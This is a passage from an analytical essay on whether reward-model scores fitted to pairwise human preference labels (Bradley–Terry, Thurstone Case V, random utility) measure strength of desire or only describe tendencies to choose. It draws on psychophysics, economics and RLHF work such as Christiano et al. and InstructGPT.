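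Thurstone's normal curve is an exception to the result for pairs. If pairwise choices match Case V exactly, and the noise is independent with a common distribution, that distribution must be normal. Thurstone seems to have assumed this in 1927, nine years before Harald Cramér proved the theorem behind it. The exception disappears if the noise can be correlated. For example, a judge's mood might add the same boost to every response on a given occasion. The boost cancels in each comparison, so it could have any distribution without changing the choices. Yellott concluded that without independence there is "no hope" of identifying the distribution from choices.

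Pairwise choices can be modelled without even assuming that the chooser compares two inner values. In 1969 the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model in which an animal's level of excitation fluctuates and each option has a threshold, lower for preferred options. If the excitation exceeds only one threshold, the animal picks that option. If it exceeds both, the animal picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the animal makes no choice until the level changes. If the animal picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, this model predicts that it picks A over C 87.5% of the time, compared with 90% under Bradley–Terry and 91% under Case V. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's pairwise data very well.

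The labels for reward models are mostly pairwise, so a good fit to them cannot show which inner process produced the choices. Choices from larger sets would help only someone who already assumes that judges compare noisy values, because the Gumbel model, the urn and the bare choice axiom all make the same predictions for sets of every size. Yellott noted that anyone who started from the axiom could treat Thurstone's mechanism as "redundant excess baggage".

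### How the link function changes the distances

The distances between scores hardly depend on the inner process when win rates are moderate, but they do when win rates are lopsided, which is a problem for a developer who does not know the process. The table shows the gap that each link function assigns to three win rates. The models use different units, so the last two columns express each gap as a multiple of the gap for 75%.

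| Win rate | Gap, Case V | Gap, Bradley–Terry | Relative to 75%, Case V | Relative to 75%, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

On the normal scale, a response that wins 99% of the time is 3.4 times as far ahead of its rival as one that wins 75% of the time. On the logistic scale, it is 4.2 times as far ahead, because the logistic curve has heavier tails and near certainty therefore requires a larger lead.

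Data rarely show whether Bradley–Terry or Case V fits better. Bradley compared the choice to the one between logits and probits in drug testing, where statisticians use both curves and get much the same answers. He also cited a 1958 comparison in which the two models gave very similar results on tests of typewriter carbon paper. If we stretch one scale so that the curves agree at 75%, a gap at which Case V predicts 99% is one at which Bradley–Terry predicts 97.8%. An experimenter would need several hundred judgements of the same pair to tell these figures apart, and preference data sets seldom contain more than a few per pair.

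The difference matters more when developers use the scores for reinforcement learning. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised result, with β set to 1, a language model that was equally likely to write either of two responses ends up writing the higher-scoring one $e^{gap}$ times as often as the other, where $gap$ is the difference between their scores. For a 99% win rate, Bradley–Terry scores make this ratio 99 to 1. Case V scores, rescaled to match the Bradley–Terry gap at a 75% win rate, make it about 44 to 1. The judges' choices are the same in both cases, and the ratio changes because the developer picked a different curve.

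### From video clips to language models

The best-known work to bring the formula into reward modelling is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a project on simulated robots and Atari video games. The researchers showed people two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a pick for each, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would pick one clip over the other.

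Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and describe their own rule as a special case of the "Luce-Shephard choice rule", for which they cite Luce's book and a 1957 paper by Roger Shepard. They compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one defeats the other. They do not cite Thurstone, and the sources they name are statistical and behavioural. However, they write that a reward function can serve to predict preferences if we view the estimated reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments" and assume that the probability of a choice depends exponentially on it. They offer this as a way to interpret the score and do not argue that it measures how strongly the judges wanted anything.

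The judges' task makes it harder to interpret their choices as expressions of desire. Most of the judges were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and answered the average query in three to five seconds. In one task, the instructions were to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was standing upright. A contractor who picked the upright robot was reporting which clip fitted the instruction better, and may not have cared what the robot did.

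Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with a program in place of the human judge. The program looked up the task's true reward for each clip and always picked the clip with the higher reward. On the robotics tasks, 1,400 of these labels trained agents slightly better than the true reward did, possibly because the learned reward gave the agent more useful guidance along the way. The formula produced useful scores even though both the psychological story and the assumption of random choice were false, since the program had no desires and did not choose randomly. A developer can therefore use Bradley–Terry without assuming that whatever supplies the labels has desires, but this result doesn't establish what the scores reflect when a person supplies them.

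The 2017 system also departed from the plain formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, on the grounds that people keep making mistakes even when one clip is far better. The predicted win rate then becomes

$$0.9\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + 0.05$$

which can never rise above 95%. The extra term changes the distances. A 75% win rate now implies a gap of 1.25 instead of 1.10, and a 90% win rate implies 2.83 instead of 2.20. Odds also stop multiplying exactly: if A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, the prediction for A over C is 88%. Strictly speaking, the observed choices no longer obey Luce's axiom, though the model still applies his rule to the judgements that are not random. The researchers treated the scale itself as a convention. They rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training on them, noting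 that the comparisons do not determine where the rewards lie.

OpenAI researchers applied the approach to language models in 2019. They asked judges to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained the reward model with Luce's ratio rule for four options. Choices from larger sets can be used to test the axiom, but pairs soon became the standard format. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, judges compared two summaries at a time, and OpenAI also split the rankings collected for InstructGPT into pairs for training. The usual loss today leaves out the 10% allowance for random answers.

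The formula has since spread to methods without a separate reward model. Hamilton and colleagues list the development of language models among its applications, "especially following" a 2023 paper by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues. That paper introduced direct preference optimisation, which rearranges the idealised result of reinforcement learning. If training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, up to a common factor, then the score must equal

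$$r = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\text{new probability}}{\text{old probability}} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for all responses to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant cancels when they subtract one score from the other, so they could train the language model on the comparisons directly. Each pick of A over B then makes the model more likely to write A relative to B, and the hidden number is a logarithm of how far training has moved the probability of a response.

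## The view that scores measure strength of desire

People comparing weights by hand often misjudge whether 100 grams or 102 grams is heavier, but they hardly ever confuse 100 grams with 150. The closer two weights feel, the more often people mix them up, so the error rate can serve as a measure of how far apart the weights feel. The strength reading of reward scores applies this reasoning to desire. The more strongly a judge prefers A to B, the less often a passing mood or a lapse of attention will reverse the choice. A win rate of 90% would then indicate a larger difference in desire than a win rate of 60%.

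The idea is usually named after Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the nineteenth century. In decision research, his name now stands for the premise that the more strongly someone prefers one option to another, the more likely they are to choose it (Cavagnaro and Regenwetter, 2023, *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*). This simplifies the history. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) point out in *The Fechnerian Idea* that Fechner derived his law of sensation in two ways, neither of which used just-noticeable differences, the smallest differences people can detect. Later psychologists did build scales from how often people notice a difference.

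An experimenter who doubts a scale of felt heaviness can plot it against weight in grams. Strength of desire has no such physical measure, so its scale has to be built entirely from choice probabilities. Two theorems from 1958 showed when this is possible.

### Utility from inconsistent choices

The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak started from the fact that a person offered the same pair twice may choose differently each time. Theorists could dismiss these reversals as errors. They could also count them as signs of indifference, but that would probably make people indifferent between almost everything, as Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, objected. They treated the reversals as data instead. Writing $P(A,B)$ for the probability that a person who must choose between A and B picks A, they defined a utility function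 as any assignment of numbers $u$ such that, for every four options,

$$P(A,B) \ge P(C,D) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(A)-u(B) \ge u(C)-u(D)$$

The definition requires only that a higher choice probability always goes with a larger difference in utility. It does not specify the logistic curve or any other link function.

Such numbers exist only if the choices satisfy what Davidson and Marschak called the quadruple condition: if $P(A,B) \ge P(C,D)$, then $P(A,C) \ge P(B,D)$. The condition is necessary because $u(A)-u(B) \ge u(C)-u(D)$ rearranges to $u(A)-u(C) \ge u(B)-u(D)$. Suppose a judge picks A over B 80% of the time and C over D 70% of the time. The judge must then pick A over C at least as often as B over D. If the judge picks A over C 60% of the time and B over D 65% of the time, no utilities fit, whatever the link function.

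The quadruple condition is not quite enough by itself, because the options might be too few or too unevenly spread. *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (Debreu, 1958) added a condition called solvability. As stated in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2018), solvability rules out gaps in the choice probabilities. For example, if someone picks A over B 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, there must be an option over which they pick A exactly 70% of the time. Davidson and Marschak's summary of Debreu's result also requires $P(A,C)$ to vary continuously with $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$. Under these conditions, a utility function exists and is unique except for its zero point and unit.

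Davidson and Marschak proved a similar theorem with different conditions on the spread of options. One is that any two options A and B have a stochastic midpoint, an option M such that the person picks A over M as often as M over B. Someone could use midpoints to build the scale by hand. They would assign 1 to a very good response and 0 to a poor one, then assign 0.5 to a response that loses to the good one as often as it beats the poor one. They would then find the midpoints of the two halves, assign them 0.25 and 0.75, and continue until the scale is as fine as needed. The quadruple condition guarantees that different routes to the same response give it the same position. The Archimedean condition ensures that enough small steps will always cover a large distance.

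This procedure produces a link function without assuming one. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, B is midway between A and C, so A is twice as far from C as from B. The observed win rate of A over C is then the link function's value at twice the distance between A and B. Bradley–Terry, Case V and Dawkins's threshold model all satisfy the quadruple condition, but they predict slightly different win rates at that distance.

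Reward-model data are far less rich than the theorems require. Suppose a prompt has only three responses, and A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 86%. If we set A at 1 and C at 0, the order of the probabilities requires only that B be closer to C than to A, so B could be at 0.05 or 0.45. Bradley–Terry can place B more precisely, at about 0.23, only because it assumes a logistic curve.

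Cavagnaro and Regenwetter call such curves "convenience assumptions" when researchers adopt them for statistical ease rather than for a psychological reason. They illustrate the danger with shoppers choosing among three promotions: a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and a certain $25. For a shopper who likes risk, the utilities are 45.0, 62.1 and 64.0, so the second promotion is almost as good as the third. For one who dislikes risk, they are 0.8, 2.7 and 4.5, so the second is about halfway between the other two. Yet if stronger preferences produce more reliable choices, the choice probabilities should fall in the same order for both shoppers. An analyst who assumed a normal curve could still report a narrow confidence interval for a shopper's attitude to risk, but the interval would not account for uncertainty about the curve.

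### Why call the differences strengths?

Even if the data were rich enough and the quadruple condition held, it would be a further step to say that differences in $u$ are differences in how much somebody wants things. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call a utility function absolutely cardinal if its spacing is unique without qualification, and relatively cardinal if its spacing is unique only for a given format of representation. They introduce the distinction for utilities derived from choices between lotteries, but it also applies to choice probabilities. The definition above uses a format of differences, while Bradley and Terry's worths fit the same choices in a format of ratios. If three responses have worths of 9, 3 and 1, the differences in worth are 6 and 2, while the differences in reward score are both about 1.1. The first gap in desire is therefore three times the second if worth measures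 desire, but equal to it if the score does, and no choice between the responses could show which one does.

Davidson and Marschak preferred differences because of an analogy with sensation. They quoted an old maxim of psychophysics, that "equally often noticed differences are equal" unless people notice them always or never. Everybody picks six cents over five and a fortune over nothing. If both probabilities are 1, the definition makes the two differences in utility equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". They therefore excluded choices that people always make the same way, and admitted that they had not worked out how to extend the theory to them.

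That exclusion is too narrow to protect the strength reading from the misspelled "vinegar" example. If 98% of judges pick the correctly spelled answer, the probability is below 1 and the theory applies. It then implies that the two answers differ more in value than any pair on which judges split 90 to 10, even a pair about something they care about deeply. A defender could reasonably reply that the spelling mistake is a special case because the two answers are otherwise identical, so judges have nothing to weigh against it. But the defender would then concede that the win rate depends on how easy the comparison is as well as on how much the difference matters.

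A better defence relies on other ways to measure the same differences. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, whose work with Muriel Winet supplied the axioms behind Davidson and Marschak's theorem, wanted a theory of utility differences that would cover several kinds of choice. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, described a man called Jones who owns two goods and can pay to replace each with something he likes better. If he will pay at least as much for the first replacement as for the second, the first makes at least as large a difference in utility. This assumes only that he will pay more for larger differences, not that he will pay in proportion to them. They suggested that work could replace money, and that a housewife with a toaster and a waxer could reveal the same comparison by choosing between trading the toaster for a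 waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender.

Experimenters can also use gambles to compare strengths of desire. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C to D, and can choose between a gamble that gives A or D with equal chances and one that gives C or B with equal chances. If they choose the second, the difference between C and D must be larger than the difference between A and B, because the second gamble differs from the first only in having B in place of A and C in place of D. Baccelli and Mongin recount that Suppes, Davidson and a psychologist, Sidney Siegel, could not use an ordinary coin in such an experiment because people seemed to prefer heads to tails or the reverse. Instead, they had a die engraved with two nonsense syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ, each on three faces.

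If payments, exchanges, gambles and win rates all put the differences in the same order, the natural explanation would be a single underlying quantity. This is the strongest argument for the strength reading, but it depends on evidence, because the measures might disagree. Experimenters have compared choices with response times and stated strengths for the same reason. Suppes and Winet also thought that for some purposes, such as welfare economics, there was "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection", though most economists of the time would have disagreed.

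### What the strength of a desire might be

Ordinary explanations of behaviour also appeal to a common cause. Burdman, in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, gives the example of Martha, who drives for three hours to spend a short while with Maia because she wants to see her very badly. The same strong desire could explain why she turned down another invitation, why she is miserable when the car breaks down, and why she has been thinking about the visit all week. A list of her choices would not connect her effort, her feelings and her attention. If a desire has a strength of its own, that strength explains all three, and it also explains why she chose the visit over the other invitation.

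This argument works only if those effects go together, and Burdman argues that they often do not. He distinguishes several ways a desire can be strong and thinks none is more fundamental than the others.

The most obvious sense in which a desire can be strong is that it is felt intensely. But Burdman's desire to see his daughter again is among his strongest, and he feels nothing in particular while he is writing and confident that he will see her soon. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon, and he attributes this to their expectations, not to a change in how much they want a cigarette. A desire can also be strong in its power to move someone to act, but this is hard to apply to desires the person can do nothing about, such as wanting a distant war to end. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly hold that to want something is for the brain's learning system to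 treat it as a reward, and that the size of the reward signal determines the strength of the desire. Burdman accepts that desires have this aspect too, but doubts that it is all there is to their strength.

He adds two measures that take longer to observe. Persistence is how long a desire lasts and how well it survives discouragement, as with an athlete who still wants to compete after years of strict diets and hard training. Recurrence is how often the desire returns to mind. A teenager who wants an electric guitar may think about it several times a day and find it hard to stop. Addictive cravings return remarkably often, although a single craving may not be especially intense or impossible to resist.

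Of these kinds of strength, the power to move someone to act is the best candidate for what a reward score measures. A label takes a moment and records only a pick, so it gives no direct evidence about persistence, recurrence or feeling. But the closer strength comes to meaning a tendency to choose, the less the strength reading adds to the choice-tendency reading. On Burdman's account the two are still distinct, because motivational strength is a causal power that lies behind behaviour. A man whom lightning has permanently paralysed can no longer try to do anything, yet there is a fact about which of his desires was stronger at the time. On this version of the strength reading, such a power exists in the judge and the score tracks it. The claim that the judge would feel more disappointed to lose A than B is bolder, and win rates alone are poor evidence for it.

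Another question is whether desires have separate strengths at all. The philosopher Armin Schulz asked in 2015 whether the mind's basic motivating states are desires, each directed at one thing, or preferences, each of which compares two. If desires are basic, a preference for A over B follows from the strengths of two desires, so only ten strengths are needed to settle all 45 comparisons among ten responses. This would also explain why comparisons tend to be consistent with each other, as a formula with one number per response requires. If preferences are basic, there could be graded preferences without graded desires, because a judge could strongly prefer A to B without wanting A by any particular amount. Some theories of choice work this way. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter mention regret theory, which calculates how strongly someone prefers one gamble to another directly from the pair.

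The Bradley–Terry formula fits the view that desires are basic and preferences derive from them, but doesn't require it. Only differences between scores affect the formula's predictions, so it can describe basic preferences equally well if their strengths happen to add up, so that the preference for A over C is as strong as the preferences for A over B and B over C combined. Even if desires are basic, the zero point is arbitrary, so the scores cannot show whether the judge wants either response at all. At best, a difference in score measures how much more the judge wants one response than the other.

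### What must be true of the judge

Interpreting a score difference as a difference in desire requires three assumptions beyond the formula. First, some real magnitude in the judge, of one of the kinds above, must differ between the responses and influence the choice. Second, the random part of the choice must not depend on which responses the judge is comparing. Third, the link function must be correct; otherwise the distances between scores will be wrong, even if their order is right.

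The middle assumption is easy to overlook, but if it fails, the scores can seriously misrepresent strength of desire. Suppose a judge wants A more than B by one unit, and C more than D by the same amount. A and B are short answers about a kettle, and the judge's impression of each varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. C and D are long answers about pensions, which are harder to take in, so the standard deviation for each is 2. If the fluctuations are normal and independent, Thurstone's equation gives A a win rate of 92% and C a win rate of 64%. Bradley–Terry turns these rates into score differences of about 2.5 and 0.6. The first is more than four times the second only because the short answers are easier to compare. More labels would not remove this discrepancy, because they would only make the estimates of 92% and 64% more precise.

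### Wanting a response and judging it

Annotators usually judge responses by criteria they are given, rather than choosing what they themselves want. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could reverse a verdict on the same two responses without any change in what he or she wanted.

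Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant is an even clearer case. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses in ordinary conversations, but the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour. Those choices don't imply that the workers wanted harmful responses, and Anthropic treated the less harmful response as the preferred one when it trained its reward models.

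Annotators presumably want to be paid and to do the job properly, so desire plays some part in their choices. But that desire is the same whichever response fits the instructions, so it explains why they answer but not why they pick A. They pick A because of a judgement about A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may, out of nerves, become disposed to serve that way. This disposition does not show that the player wants to double-fault. Similarly, an annotator can be reliably disposed to pick A under a certain instruction without wanting A.

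Some philosophers hold "guise of the good" theories, on which wanting something partly consists in believing that it is good. An annotator who judges A to be better would then already have part of what it takes to want A. Burdman reviews the standard objections, which are that infants and animals seem to want things without forming beliefs about their value, and that a severely depressed man who thinks himself unworthy may want bad things to happen to him. Even if these objections failed, the theory would do little to support the view that scores measure strength of desire, because, as Burdman presents it, the strength of a desire would depend on how firmly the person holds the belief. An annotator can be certain that the answer without the spelling mistake is better and also think it only slightly better. That certainty would raise the win rate, and therefore the score difference, even though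 the annotator judged the difference in quality to be small.

Defenders of the strength reading have a good reply. They can say that scores measure degrees of judged quality instead of degrees of desire. One answer can seem slightly or far more accurate than another, and a scale of such differences need not involve anyone's desires, as with Thurstone's handwriting specimens. If the noise is the same for every pair and the link function is right, a score difference could measure how much better one response seems by the standard in the instructions.

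The boundary between the two kinds of judgement is not always sharp. For borderline cases, OpenAI's instructions told annotators to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task. To answer that, an annotator might imagine having the user's problem and consider what they would want. Someone who asks their own question and picks the answer they would rather keep is even closer to expressing a desire. But in the conversations where Anthropic's crowdworkers looked for the worse of two replies, their choices reflected how harmful each reply seemed, if they reflected any magnitude at all.

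## The view that scores only describe tendencies to choose

On the choice-tendency reading, scores don't have to correspond to any quantity inside the judge, such as the strength of a desire. If a reward model scores A 1.1 above B, it predicts odds of about three to one that a judge will pick A, and the gap means only that. This is still a substantial claim, and anyone can check it against new labels. Similarly, an insurer can measure precisely how much more often young drivers crash than middle-aged ones, and set premiums accordingly, without knowing whether the cause is recklessness or inexperience.

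The odds apply to particular judges, following particular instructions and choosing between two responses at a time. They may change if any of these conditions does. For much of the twentieth century, most economists took a similar view of utility, holding that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences.

### Utility as an order

Economists once largely agreed that people seek pleasure and that utility measures how much of it they get. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure these amounts accurately. He concluded that social scientists should compare them only as more or less.

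Economists could give up amounts of utility because their theory of demand did not require them. They had explained demand by assuming that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, which makes sense only if utility comes in amounts. Pareto and his successors, including John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in 1934, derived the essentials of the theory from each consumer's ranking of baskets of goods. Utility in the new theory is ordinal, which means that any numbers that put the baskets in the right order can represent it.

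Baccelli and Mongin divide this doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims: utility numbers only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and observers can learn only that ranking from choices. Economists often treated these claims as one. Hicks meant to restrict the concept of utility, but he also restricted that of preference. In his theory, it makes no sense to ask whether someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than they prefer tea to herbal tea.

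### Judges with rankings and no strengths

Real people don't always make the same choice from the same menu, as a consumer with one fixed ranking would. *Probabilising the consumer* describes several attempts by economists in the 1950s to build this variation into the theory. In 1960, H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proposed keeping the ranking but letting it change from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever available option ranks highest at the time, so the probability of choosing A is the total probability of all the rankings that put A above the other available options.

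Block and Marschak's random utility model needs only a ranking of the options on each occasion, as Batley (2007) stresses in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, although such models are usually presented as fixed values plus noise. He gives the example of a person who chooses among three options on five occasions. Two options always have utilities of 2 and 3, while the third has a utility of 1 on three occasions and 4 on the other two. The person therefore picks the option worth 3 three times and the third option twice. Squaring every utility changes none of these choices, because it preserves the order.

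Rankings of this kind can reproduce the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In a hypothetical example, responses A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, which correspond to reward scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Each of 210 judges ranks the three strictly but has no strength of preference. The table shows how many judges hold each ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Share of judges | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
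| A, B, C | 0.381 | 80 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 48 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 10 |

The shares come from filling each place in the ranking in turn, with probabilities proportional to the weights. A comes first with probability 4/7. Once A is removed, B comes next with probability 2/3, so the probability of A first and B second is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.381.

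Of the 210 judges, 140 (80 + 40 + 20) put A above B. This is two thirds, which matches the Bradley–Terry prediction of 4/(4 + 2). The formula also correctly predicts that two thirds (140) put B above C and four fifths (168) put A above C. When the judges choose among all three responses, 120 pick A, 60 pick B and 30 pick C, so Luce's choice axiom holds as well. With enough labels from these judges, a developer would recover the scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. These graded scores come from counting judges, none of whom has a graded preference. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model therefore does not presuppose graded desires, even when the fit is perfect.

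The example does not show that real judges lack such desires, only that the same labels could have come from judges without any.

The 210 judges differ from one another, whereas Block and Marschak's theory was about one person who varies. Daniel McFadden, whose work made random utility a standard tool of applied economics, wrote in a 1976 passage quoted by Batley that the two cases are "formally equivalent": one person can draw a new utility function for each choice, or many people with fixed utility functions can each choose once. Batley suggests that this was a practical move, since economists seldom had repeated choices by the same person. Developers of reward models usually don't have them either. Moving from one person to a population also changed what the noise stood for. In 1974 McFadden described it as the individual's idiosyncrasies of taste, but by 2000 he was calling it "unobserved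 factors", which could include anything the analyst had failed to measure.

Pairwise labels do not even show which rankings the judges hold. Suppose instead that 112 judges rank the responses A, B, C, while 28 rank them A, C, B, another 28 rank them B, A, C, and 42 rank them C, B, A. The three pairwise results are again 140, 140 and 168, so the reward scores are the same as before. But when these judges choose the best of all three, 140 pick A, 28 pick B and 42 pick C. C is now a more popular first choice than B, although B has the higher score. A score fitted to pairs describes how people choose between two responses and may not carry over to larger sets.

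### How an ordinal theory acquires a cardinal scale

Block and Marschak's theory uses only order, so the spacing between scores must come from elsewhere. Batley traces it to the practical version of the model, which gives each option a fixed value and adds noise whose distribution does not depend on that value. Changing the spacing of the fixed values before adding the noise changes the choices, while changing the spacing of the totals afterwards does not, as long as their order stays the same. For example, squaring the scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 gives 1.92, 0.48 and 0, which keeps their order but raises the predicted win rate of A over B from 67% to 81%.

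Batley accepts the cardinal version as a working tool, as long as users draw only ordinal conclusions from it. To test a conclusion, he stretches the utilities in a way that preserves their order and checks whether the conclusion changes. He applies this test to three quantities economists often calculate: the extra utility from improving a feature of an option, the value of that feature in money, and the gain or loss to consumers when a price changes.

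The size of the extra utility depends on the scale, but economists mostly use it to work out a value in money, which doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose a minute's delay lowers a commuter's utility by 0.04 and an extra pound on the fare lowers it by 0.20. A minute is then worth 20 pence. Stretching the scale multiplies both effects by the same factor, which cancels when we divide one by the other.

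Calculations of gains and losses are less secure. Suppose a bus fare rises by 50 pence and a commuter's bus trips fall from 60 to 40. A common approximation multiplies the 50 pence by the average number of trips, 50, which gives a loss of £25. If the analyst has observed both trip figures, the calculation needs only an ordinal theory. But if the 40 is a forecast from fitted utilities, the calculation depends on the spacing of those utilities. Another common method, the log sum, calculates the loss from the drop in the best utility the commuter can expect, so it always depends on the spacing. Batley concludes that much of this practice breaks the rules of the theory it is based on.

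Someone who holds the choice-tendency reading can accept forecasts more readily than Batley does. The forecast of 40 trips relies on a cardinal scale, but it is a scale of choice probabilities, and we can check the forecast by counting trips. The log sum estimates how much money would compensate the commuter, which we cannot check by counting trips. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, makes a similar distinction for reward models. He identifies the Bradley–Terry reward model as the economists' binary logit, the two-option form of McFadden's model. But he denies that optimising for preferences amounts to an analysis of welfare unless the learned reward has "a structural interpretation", which requires defending an account of how the choices arise from what people value.

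### Cardinal utility based on choices

Baccelli and Mongin's three claims distinguish several kinds of cardinalism. The older economists rejected the claim that utility numbers only represent preferences, because they thought of utility as a feeling of satisfaction. In 1934 Oskar Lange accepted that claim but held that people can compare differences between their preferences as well as rank options. He and his followers generally relied on introspection for evidence, and Allen insisted that acts of choice could not express such comparisons. Patrick Suppes disagreed with Allen. He thought that preferences differ in strength and that suitable choices can reveal these differences. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend this position, which they call choice-based cardinalism.

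Baccelli and Mongin apply two conditions to each of Suppes's methods: it must use genuine choices, and the resulting differences in utility must represent differences in preference. Choices between trades, such as a toaster for a waffle iron or a waxer for a blender, meet both conditions. Choices between gambles are genuine, but without further axioms the differences in utility describe only attitudes to risk. Choice probabilities also come from genuine choices, but Baccelli and Mongin reject this evidence because they hold that the probabilities cannot represent differences in preference.

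Proponents of this view point out that the axioms mention only probabilities. A theorem such as Debreu's can show that utilities with the right spacing exist, but it cannot show that the spacing represents how much more someone prefers one thing to another. This point seems correct. Proponents also argue that theorists developed probabilistic choice for people who have no stable ranking or make mistakes in following one, and that it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ordering of preference differences. This argument is less convincing, because someone who makes mistakes could still have strong and weak preferences and make fewer mistakes about the strong ones, as the strength reading assumes.

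Baccelli and Mongin also use an example that the statistician Leonard Savage sent to Luce. A boy can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, though he leans slightly towards the pony. He can't decide between the pony and a better bicycle either, though he leans slightly towards the bicycle. But he always takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one, without hesitating. Suppose he chooses the option he leans towards 52% of the time. Bradley–Terry then makes each gap in score 0.08, and the two gaps add up to 0.16, so he should take the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time.

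Random rankings can reproduce the boy's choices. On 48% of occasions he puts both bicycles above the pony, on 48% he puts the pony above both, and on the remaining 4% he puts it between them. The better bicycle always ranks above the ordinary one. Graded values can also reproduce his choices if the values of the two bicycles rise and fall together. But then a small difference in value makes the choice between the bicycles certain, and the win rate no longer shows how large the difference is. The example also limits the choice-tendency reading, since no set of Bradley–Terry scores would describe the boy's tendencies correctly.

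### Replies on behalf of strength

Someone who believes that scores measure strength can object that real judges contradict themselves. If all 210 judges had fixed rankings, each would give the same answer every time they compared A and B. If each judge instead drew a new ranking every time from the shares in the table, two answers from the same judge would agree only 56% of the time (two thirds squared plus one third squared). Asking judges twice can therefore show how much of the variation lies within people. Any reversals would rule out the simplest version of the example, in which everybody has a fixed ranking. They would not show that anyone has graded desires, because Block and Marschak's theory allows one person's ranking to change.

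A deeper reply is that random rankings need an explanation too. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and most ways of distributing judges among them would not fit Bradley–Terry. The fit can be poor even with three responses. Suppose 70 judges rank them A, B, C, another 70 rank them B, C, A, and another 70 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B two thirds of the time, and B beats C equally often. From those rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but A wins only a third of those comparisons. So when the model does fit, something must explain the pattern, and a single graded value for each response would be a simple explanation.

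Economists have met the same difficulty with gambles. People often choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga modelled each person as having a set of rankings and drawing one at random for each decision. Some distributions of rankings reproduced the pattern, but Braga had reservations about them. A theory that allows any distribution can fit a lot of behaviour without explaining it.

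This reply shows that a good fit needs an explanation, but the explanation need not be strength of desire. Suppose judges know seven criteria for a good answer, of which four favour A, two favour B and one favours C. A judge comparing two responses goes through the criteria in whatever order they come to mind until one favours either response, then picks that response. The judge picks A over B with probability 4/6, and the rankings occur in exactly the shares shown in the table. This is the urn from the discussion of Luce's axiom, with criteria in place of balls. The number of criteria favouring each response is a graded quantity, but the judge never counts them and does not want A by any particular amount.

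The most ambitious reply is that graded values, disturbed by passing moods, would explain both how individuals waver and the proportions in a group. That would favor the graded account, other things being equal, but choices alone cannot confirm it. A model of noisy values also produces a ranking on every occasion, which is the order of the values after the noise is added. Adding independent Gumbel noise to 1.39, 0.69 and 0 produces the shares in the table exactly. The two accounts therefore predict the same choices from every set of responses.

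Defenders of the graded account need other evidence, such as the payments and response times mentioned earlier. A distribution of rankings predicts neither, so finding that either one matches the score gaps would support a graded cause. It would not show what that cause was, since judges might also decide faster because two responses were easy to tell apart.

### Whether preference is a mental state

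Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether preference is a state of mind, which is a separate question from whether it has degrees. Hicks and Allen replaced amounts of utility with ordinal preferences but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still thought of preferences as mental evaluations. The log-odds of a choice, by contrast, are cardinal but describe behaviour. Someone can therefore accept the choice-tendency reading and still believe that every judge has real preferences.

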